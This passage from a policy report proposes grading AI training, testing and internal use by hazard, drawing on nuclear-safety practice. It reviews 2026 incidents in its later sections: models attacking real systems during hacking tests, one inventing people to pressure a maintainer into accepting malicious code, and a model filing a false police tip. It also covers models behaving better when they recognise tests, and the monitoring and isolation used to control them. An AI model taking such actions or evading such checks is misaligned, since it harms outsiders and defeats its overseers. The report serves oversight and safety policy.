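In return, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists them: loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test, and a cap on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

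Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models supports the objection about reinforcement learning. It sets each model's loss beside its score on a capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. o3 also scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, at almost the same loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

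OpenAI's longer record partly supports this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so a loss limit would have missed most of the progress in between. But loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, which makes it a more useful warning now than it was in 2025. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale, so a limit of 0.70 would be as hard to justify from first principles as one of 10²⁶ FLOP.

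#### Can anyone compare the numbers?

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which affects the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, with a total loss of 1,400. If one company's system splits the passage into 1,400 tokens, the loss per token is 1.0. If another's splits it into 2,000, the loss per token is 0.7. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raises this objection and adds that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Kaplan accepts that only the slopes, not the figures themselves, are directly comparable between the two companies.

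An outside body could probably fix this by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think a third party could build a shared test fairly easily.

Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens zero probability, so its loss is infinite and it looks very weak, even though it might be extremely capable. An auditor would catch this but might miss subtler tricks, and honest changes in training could also make the numbers hard to interpret. Companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly if somebody lifted or broke it. Larsen and colleagues still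 support the proposal because even a temporary limit would provide more time, and developers could add to it later.

Kaplan proposes instead to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed reporting how much research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer than loss to what people fear, but they are harder for a competitor or a regulator to check.

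The two companies are closer than they appear in the exchange, since Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone. Kaplan is right that a limit on loss alone would be easy to get around. But a developer can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning and most capability tests. An unexpectedly low loss would be a good reason to run those tests earlier and to keep the model away from important systems until they are done.

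## Matching scrutiny to the grade in AI training, testing and internal use

An AI developer that has graded a model still has to decide what the grade requires. DOE ties each hazard category to a fixed set of documents and approvals. AI companies and legislators have also written lists of duties, but most depend on the model regardless of what people are doing with it. Many also start only when the model is nearly finished.

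### What each grade requires now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives two sets of measures for each capability threshold, one that Anthropic plans to carry out itself and one that it thinks the whole industry should carry out.

At the lower weapons threshold, the two sets are similar. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It also rewards outsiders who find ways around them and guards the model's parameters against theft.

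At the AI research threshold, Anthropic's recommendations for developers differ from its own plans. It recommends that developers reach roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organization, which would mean holding off very well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and test its models' behavior systematically.

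Anthropic separates the two because it believes that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had previously committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, and only while it believes the lead is significant.

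DOE's method doesn't allow this argument, because a kilogram of plutonium is no less dangerous because another site handles its plutonium badly. Anthropic may still be right about the total risk to society. The policy at least makes the argument harder to use quietly. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the company's responsible scaling officer decide.

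Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model graded "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A "Critical" model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI first applied the "Critical" grade in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It tightened security while it gathered more evidence, then confirmed the grade on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. DOE's initial screening also applies the higher grade until somebody justifies a lower one.

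Google DeepMind (2025) aims to address risks "in proportion to their severity", which is close to DOE's definition of the graded approach. Its teams must write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risks are acceptable, before releasing a model that has reached certain capability levels. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had extended this requirement to large-scale internal rollouts. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, adds "tracked" capability levels in some domains.

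The law adds a second set of grades, which may not match a company's own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, depends on compute thresholds, while the company's Preparedness Framework does not.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the approach as letting companies design their own practices while government bodies check their claims. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to get approval before training or releasing a model.

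The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable by criteria they write themselves. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the code also requires them to have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

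### When the duties begin

| Stage | Company frameworks | Laws and the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | OpenAI wants a safety case before it starts or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run | SB 53 covers a developer once it starts a run above the compute threshold; the EU requires notice within two weeks of a developer knowing that a model will pass its threshold |
| During training | OpenAI isolates and monitors frontier runs; Anthropic plans full logs at its AI research threshold | Signatories to the EU code keep assessing the risks |
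| Internal use | OpenAI tests the model first; Google DeepMind requires a safety case for some large rollouts; Anthropic publishes an analysis of some models afterward | SB 53 requires regular summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Release | All three companies test the model and apply safeguards according to its capabilities | SB 53 requires a public report on the model; the EU code requires a report to regulators |

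OpenAI has the most detailed rules for models before release. It published them in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the controls at each stage.

During research, OpenAI assumes it cannot yet trust the model's behavior, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of separation. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. Staff can also use a central system to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researchers did not build a stop function into their programs.

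When OpenAI moves a model into internal use, the model gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily staff can monitor it, partly by replaying records of real coding work. At release, OpenAI adds a public report of test results and, for its most capable models, testing by outsiders.

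Anthropic's rule for internal use allows staff to use a model before the company publishes its risk analysis. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose much greater risks, from misaligned behavior or automated research, than the models it has already analyzed. If staff start using a model on March 1 and the company makes that determination on April 1, the analysis is due on May 1, after two months of use. A DOE contractor that operated a new HC-3 building for two months before submitting its safety basis would be breaking the law.

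The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It also warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage those risks.

### Research that has no grade

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares twelve company policies and identifies capability thresholds as a common element. These thresholds grade the model rather than the experiment. A researcher might train a small model to deceive people in order to study deception, or try a new way of rewarding a model for finishing tasks. If the model is below every threshold, neither experiment has a grade, however unusual it is.

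Two companies have gone partly beyond this. One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. It applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and hide what they are doing.

In August, OpenAI began to grade individual computing jobs, which it calls workloads. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the strictest security applies to every workload that involves Astra and to every cyber-related workload, whichever model it uses. A hacking experiment on a weaker model therefore gets the strictest security too.

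This is close to how the NIH guidelines grade genetic experiments by type. It still leaves out research that is new but has nothing to do with hacking.

### A scheme built on DOE's logic

The scheme below is an illustration. No company or government uses it, and its grades, limits and staff hours are invented. It grades projects instead of models and borrows three rules from the nuclear and laboratory world:

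1. Reviewers judge the hazard as if the model's refusals, the filters and the isolation had all failed.
2. The worst factor sets the grade, as EFCOG recommends for buildings with several hazards. The scheme does not add up scores, because nobody knows how much capability equals how much access.
3. Changes to the work face the same questions at every grade.

| Factor | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
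|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Far below every capability threshold | Close enough to a threshold that staff need fresh tests | At a threshold, or unknown because the model does not exist yet |
| Access | No tools | Tools or live websites | The developer's own code, training systems or model parameters |
| Safeguards | The project leaves them on, or the model is too weak to need any | The project switches some off | The project switches them off and outsiders can use the model |
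| Reversibility | Staff can delete everything and start again | Outsiders could be affected, but the developer could probably put it right | The harm could be lasting or widespread |
| Novelty | A repeat of approved work | A known method in a new setting | A method or scale that no approved analysis covers |

Under the first rule, safeguards cannot lower a project's grade, but switching one off can raise it, because someone outside the team should agree to removing a layer of protection.

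The novelty row will sometimes put harmless work in Grade 3, as the IAEA's top category does for research reactors. The team can ask for a lower grade once it has shown that the new method adds no serious hazard.

#### An interpretability study on an old small model

Suppose two interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside models, want to know how a one-billion-parameter model represents place names. Anyone has been able to download this model for years. Even with no safeguards and a live internet connection, it could do only what strangers can already do with their own copies.

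The study is Grade 1 on every factor. Its most hazardous possible result is a finding that also applies to stronger models, such as a way to switch off refusals. The researchers would have to report such a finding before publishing it or trying it on a current model.

#### A reinforcement learning run with live internet access

A second team trains a mid-sized model to answer questions by searching real websites. The model is far below every capability threshold, but it makes 100,000 attempts with about 20 web actions each, or two million in total. A person who spent 30 seconds checking each action would need about 16,700 hours, more than eight years of full-time work, so most of the checking has to be automatic.

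The training could strengthen bad habits that lead to correct answers, such as guessing a password or getting another company's chatbot to do the work. The developer cannot take back a message or form the model has sent, but it can usually contact the recipient and correct the problem. Access and reversibility put the run in Grade 2.

The team's analysis should first explain why saved copies of websites would not be enough. If the team needs live sites, it could restrict the model to reading pages. The model could still send a message in the address of a page it requests, so the monitor has to inspect the requests too.

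OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covers. At that rate, monitoring $500,000 of model use would cost about $100,000.

With a frontier model, the same project would be Grade 3. The reviewers should probably refuse live access altogether, since OpenAI now considers offline training the responsible way to develop frontier models.

#### A frontier training run

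A third team plans to train the company's most capable model yet, using 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model's capability is still unknown, so the run starts at Grade 3.

The safety case could follow the guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026. OpenAI is still putting these into practice and states the requirement for reinforcement learning, not pretraining. As 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the safety case covers how training shapes the model's behavior and how the company contains and monitors the model. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team must respond. The senior reviewers include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.

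All of these people work for the company, so the illustrative scheme adds an outside reviewer who can also hold the run. The scheme requires tests each time the training compute doubles, starting at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the run takes 90 days at a steady rate, the tests fall on about days 11, 23, 45 and 90. The last gap of 45 days is too long, so the scheme also allows no more than 30 days between tests.

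In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a minimum wait between the end of training and staff using the model for ordinary work. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact parameters, with an auditor, and could use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The developer could continue training in the meantime, so a short wait would leave few chips idle.

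| | Interpretability study | Internet run | Frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grade** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Analysis** | One-page form with the model, the data, the expected results and what could go wrong | Written hazard analysis, including a what-if session with a security engineer | Safety case and dissent report, updated after each round of tests |
| **Approver** | A trained colleague outside the project | Safety and security reviewers outside the team | Senior reviewers with individual vetoes, plus an outside reviewer |
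| **Limits** | This model and data only, no tools | Approved sites, no logins or payments, a cap on attempts, automatic stop if monitoring fails | A compute ceiling, no internet, scheduled tests, 10 days before internal use |
| **Records** | The form and an experiment log | Every web request, every alert and the response to it | Tamper-proof logs, a copy of each tested version, and all vetoes and dissents |
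| **Review time** | Half an hour | 20 hours | 1,000 hours |

### Changes that force a review at any grade

In an AI version of DOE's unreviewed safety question process, any of the following would force a review, even in a Grade 1 project:

- The model gets a new tool, account, network connection or source of sensitive data.
- The team adopts a new training method or changes what it rewards.
- Someone removes or weakens a safeguard, including a monitor.
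- The team replaces the model with a more capable one.
- The project produces a result that nobody on it can explain.

The researcher and a trained colleague then ask three questions. Could the change make a harm that the analysis covers more likely or more serious? Could it allow a kind of harm that the analysis does not cover? Could it cause a safeguard to fail in a new way? If every answer is no, they record the reasons and carry on. If any answer is yes, the change goes to the approver for the next grade up, or to the full Grade 3 panel if the project is already in the top grade.

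If the researchers studying place names wanted to let their small model run short programs on an isolated computer, they could probably answer no to all three questions within ten minutes. A team that wanted to give a half-trained frontier model the same tool would have to answer yes to at least one.

Unlike the other triggers, an unexplained result has already happened, so the team should stop the affected run before investigating, just as a DOE contractor first puts a building in a safe condition. Suppose a model's score on a programming test jumps from 12 to 60 percent overnight. The answers may have leaked into its training data, the model may have found a way to cheat, or it may really have improved. Each explanation calls for a different response, and a real improvement could change the project's grade.

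"Unexplained" also needs a definition, or busy researchers will find an explanation for every result. So even on the one-page form, the team writes down in advance the range of results it expects. Any result well outside that range counts as unexplained.

OpenAI's guidelines contain the closest existing equivalent. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a security flaw, the company must immediately activate a plan to pause all affected training runs. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

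Anthropic's policy is looser about changes. If Anthropic departs from the safeguards described in a risk report, it must either return to them or track and report the change, generally in a later report. It publishes these reports every three to six months, so the public could learn of a weaker safeguard six months after the change.

### Whether research moves too fast for this

Researchers could object that they run too many experiments to review them all. The invented hours give a rough idea of the burden. Say a company starts 1,000 projects in three months, of which 950 are Grade 1, 48 are Grade 2 and two are Grade 3:

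(950 × 0.5) + (48 × 20) + (2 × 1,000) = 3,435 hours

One person works about 480 hours in three months, so the reviews would occupy about seven people. If half the projects also needed an hour-long review of a change, the company would need one more reviewer. The two frontier runs account for well over half of the review hours, and the 950 small projects account for 14 percent.

Delays at the top grade cause losses far beyond staff time. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It also acknowledged "great cost and delays" from rebuilding its research environments. Much of that delay came from adding security after the models had become dangerous enough to need it. A company that had graded the work earlier could have built the safeguards while the models were still weak.

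The two leading companies also disagreed about whether a pause was necessary. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic concluded that its most capable models did not require one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

Deadlines can make tests worse. In 2024 Anthropic admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and said the extra time had improved them. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That was reasonable in 2024, but a model can now change a great deal in six months. It may be better to run quick tests often, and slower, more thorough ones only when the quick tests show something new.

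### The developer grades itself

A DOE contractor needs federal approval for its safety basis, but AI developers mostly approve their own safety assessments. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer approve its risk reports, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of company leaders. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new capability levels but found that the framework still relied on internal judgment with little external accountability.

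The weakness showed in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. Fortune (2026) asked whether those models met OpenAI's Critical threshold. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought they did on a plain reading of the policy. OpenAI did not answer directly but promised a technical report after its review, and no outside body had the authority to settle the matter.

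Embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to its own staff's, could fill part of the gap. According to Charnock and colleagues, there have been two so far. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July break-in.

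Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would control the conclusions. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

Continuous assessment would greatly increase the time spent on assessment. Three weeks of one person's time is about 15 working days, while a permanent team of four would provide about 1,000 a year, more than 60 times as much. A team of four would still be small for a company with thousands of employees.

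Like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the evaluators could not give orders. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body. Few governments are prepared to decide such cases yet. The UK institute wants to help develop standards but does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

Illinois comes closest to compulsory outside review. Its law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. However, the auditor checks compliance with the law, so a company could pass even if one of its models was in the wrong grade.

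### Finding qualified and independent reviewers

Few people understand frontier models well enough to challenge a developer's safety case, and developers employ many of those who do. *Trust but Verify* is a small example. By the time it came out in November 2026, one of its writers had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

Evaluators' expertise does not help much without access to what they are investigating. Those who investigated the break-in at OpenAI could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

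Where a company places its own experts also affects their independence. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had moved responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the group and said its specialists all reported to the head of safety. The reporting line matters because a specialist who answered to the leader of a training run would be reviewing their own boss's work.

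Anthropic has written useful rules for outside reviewers. Neither the reviewing organization nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers receive a nearly complete risk report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But the policy requires this review only when the trust asks for one, or when a report both covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk.

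The rules also exclude teams whose income, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them. A reviewer that earned 80 percent of its income from those companies could still qualify. Governments could remove that dependence by charging developers a fee and choosing the reviewers themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and those companies do not choose their inspectors.

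## Finding AI work that was graded too low

In 2026 several AI models acted on real computers and people during tests that their evaluators had expected to be harmless to outsiders. Neither Anthropic nor the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a grade for each test, so nobody can look up which tests were graded too low. But both have described what precautions they took, what the models did and what they changed afterward. These accounts are enough to judge whether the precautions fit the hazard, though the organizations rarely describe the incidents in those terms.

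### Open internet and no filters

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. It asked seven AI models to find a protected piece of data in each network, and ran the exercise 122 times. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left the internet on, so that the models could download tools and show their full ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, both choices were common practice in testing frontier models. AISI isolated the models from its other systems but had no purpose-built monitor to watch the runs as they happened.

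On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. A model had proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. It then reviewed all the runs and counted 19 actions beyond the scope of the test.

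| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI came close to calling this a grading error. It had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, and it admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Calling that judgment a grade is an inference, but AISI itself found that the judgment was outdated. A DOE contractor would make the same mistake if it brought a more dangerous material into a building and kept the building's old hazard category.

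A faulty prompt also contributed by making some of the tasks look impossible to solve within the rules, but AISI does not think this fully explains the behavior, because some models also broke the rules when they had everything they needed. Another cause was that AISI had not told the models to leave real people alone, and it had not been clear before that models needed this instruction.

AISI now requires a reason for giving a model internet access. It is adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It is also building finer network controls for its hacking tests. All its other evaluations already had such controls, so the tests most likely to hurt outsiders had been running with the loosest network controls.

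### Isolation that failed

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. One outside partner had built all the exercises. The models were not supposed to reach the internet, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the real internet. Anthropic had turned off its hacking safeguards, as is usual in such tests.

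Isolation was therefore the main protection for outsiders. DOE's rule against counting controls when grading a hazard would have required Anthropic to ask what the models could do if the isolation failed, and the answer would have justified closer monitoring. The conclusion that the work was graded too low is an inference. Anthropic called the behavior misaligned but narrow because the models kept to their assigned exercises and never hid evidence. It also thought the behavior unlikely in ordinary use.

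Anthropic tested whether the models would have behaved better if they had known that the targets were real. It edited a transcript, the record of what a model read, wrote and did, to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. A low grade that relied on the model's restraint would also have been wrong.

Anthropic has since deployed a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

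### A small model and a police form

Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a scheme based on capability would grade it near the bottom. In July 2026 Anthropic had it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. Haiku submitted a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website did not contain a description.

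Anthropic had instructed Haiku not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Anthropic acknowledged in a report that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). Haiku sent the tip on July 18. The police department's website flagged it as spam, and no detective received it. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, and the police, who heard about it on October 7, called the delay unacceptable.

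Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this with several other cases, some on government websites. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, for example, and reached data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that all the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the break-ins during its hacking tests.

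Anthropic did not conclude that it had graded the work too low, but it seems to have done so. The hazard came from access to live websites, and a weak model can submit a form as easily as a strong one. In the illustrative scheme for grading AI projects, live access alone would have put this work in Grade 2, where the model may visit only approved sites. That rule would have excluded randomly selected pages, because nobody can approve them in advance.

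Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). That is a sensible emergency measure, but it treats every evaluation alike. AISI's new rule that staff must justify internet access is closer to the graded approach and would be a better permanent arrangement.

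### When the test produces the wrong grade

In all these cases, the hazard came partly from the setup. A developer can also get the setup right but choose the wrong grade because it misjudged the model.

The easiest way to grade AI work too low is to stop testing too soon. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts. A tester who allows five attempts has a 10 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096), while one who allows 100 has an 87 percent chance. The first tester will probably record that the model cannot do the task. AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computation a model may use in a test changes its measured capability, and also how fast the best models appear to be improving. Testers should therefore report the budget of attempts and computation with each capability score, and that budget should be at least what a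 determined user could afford.

Tests can also become too easy to distinguish a model that solves nearly everything from a much stronger one. A commentary on Anthropic's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had reached this point. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

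A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. If it behaves better then, its good results may not carry over to real use. In its August report, AISI could not be certain when Mythos 5 had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it had believed the scenario was fictional. In October 2026 AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the model attacked the software project.

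A model might misbehave in 10 percent of real situations, but recognize 60 percent of tests and always behave well in those. Testers would see misbehavior in only 4 percent of runs (0.4 × 10 percent). If the developer's limit for the lower grade were 5 percent, the model would qualify even though its real rate was twice the limit. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any current model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations of its own assessment, including the possibilities that models recognize tests more often than the company believes, have hidden capabilities, or change suddenly as they grow.

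A grade also can't be carried over from one model to its successor. AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks like the one on the software project more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

### How fast is twice as fast?

The best-documented dispute over an AI grade is about whether Anthropic had crossed its AI research threshold. A LessWrong post, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling. It is meant as an early warning, so crossing it adds duties but does not stop the work.

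Anthropic placed itself below the threshold in its August 2026 risk report. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less sure in the confidential version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated from the numbers in the confidential one that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

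METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. It did not call the grade wrong. METR (2026) had also criticized the previous report in May, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

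#### What METR measured

METR published a separate study of the acceleration on the same day, November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR accepted no payment. The study's main measurement compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 with how fast they had improved before.

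| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, using Anthropic's own capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

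The answer also depends on which models the analyst can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who could see only the public models could argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that hard to believe. Successive estimates rose from at least 1.5 in September to 1.7 and then 1.9, so an analyst without access to those models would probably have chosen a lower grade than METR.

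METR guessed that only about 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. If 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 comes from AI, AI alone accounts for a factor of 1 + (0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.7. Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold could then depend on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part that AI causes. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had read both the study and Anthropic's policy, thought the company had already crossed it.

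Outsiders can't settle this by redoing the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's staff could recalculate DOE's plutonium threshold from published figures, but readers of METR's study mostly have to trust METR.

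#### Met by expectation

Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. By this account, the August grade had been correct and the outlook had changed.

Expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold, which weakens that defense. In August Anthropic's central estimate was already just under two, and the company presumably expected its next models to be better, so the same reasoning seems to have applied then. This is an inference, because Anthropic's August forecasts are not public.

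Using expectations is still a good idea in principle because it brings the extra precautions into force before the hazard arrives, much as a DOE contractor categorizes a building by the most material it may hold. But a company can choose when to start expecting something. Anthropic could reduce that freedom by recording a dated, numerical forecast in each risk report, which an auditor can later compare with the result.

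### The decision of May 2025

Anthropic had handled a similar doubt differently a year earlier. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold, but it could not rule this out. As a precaution, it applied stronger safeguards against theft of the model's parameters and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called these safeguards provisional. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the tests it ran before the release.

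In 2025, Anthropic required evidence for the lower grade. In August 2026, it kept the lower grade even though it thought the higher one might be right. The 2025 decision resembles OpenAI's later handling of Astra.

One reason for the difference is that the 2025 safeguards caused most users little inconvenience, because they were supposed to make Claude refuse requests on only a very narrow range of topics. Another is that the danger was more immediate, since outsiders were about to get the model. METR's agreement that the risk was low in July 2026 also counts in Anthropic's favor. But the company could have declared the research threshold provisionally met in August and withdrawn the declaration if the estimate fell. That would have required some logging and security work and perhaps caused some embarrassment.

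Safeguards can fail even when the grade is cautious. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for that period.

### Checks an auditor could run

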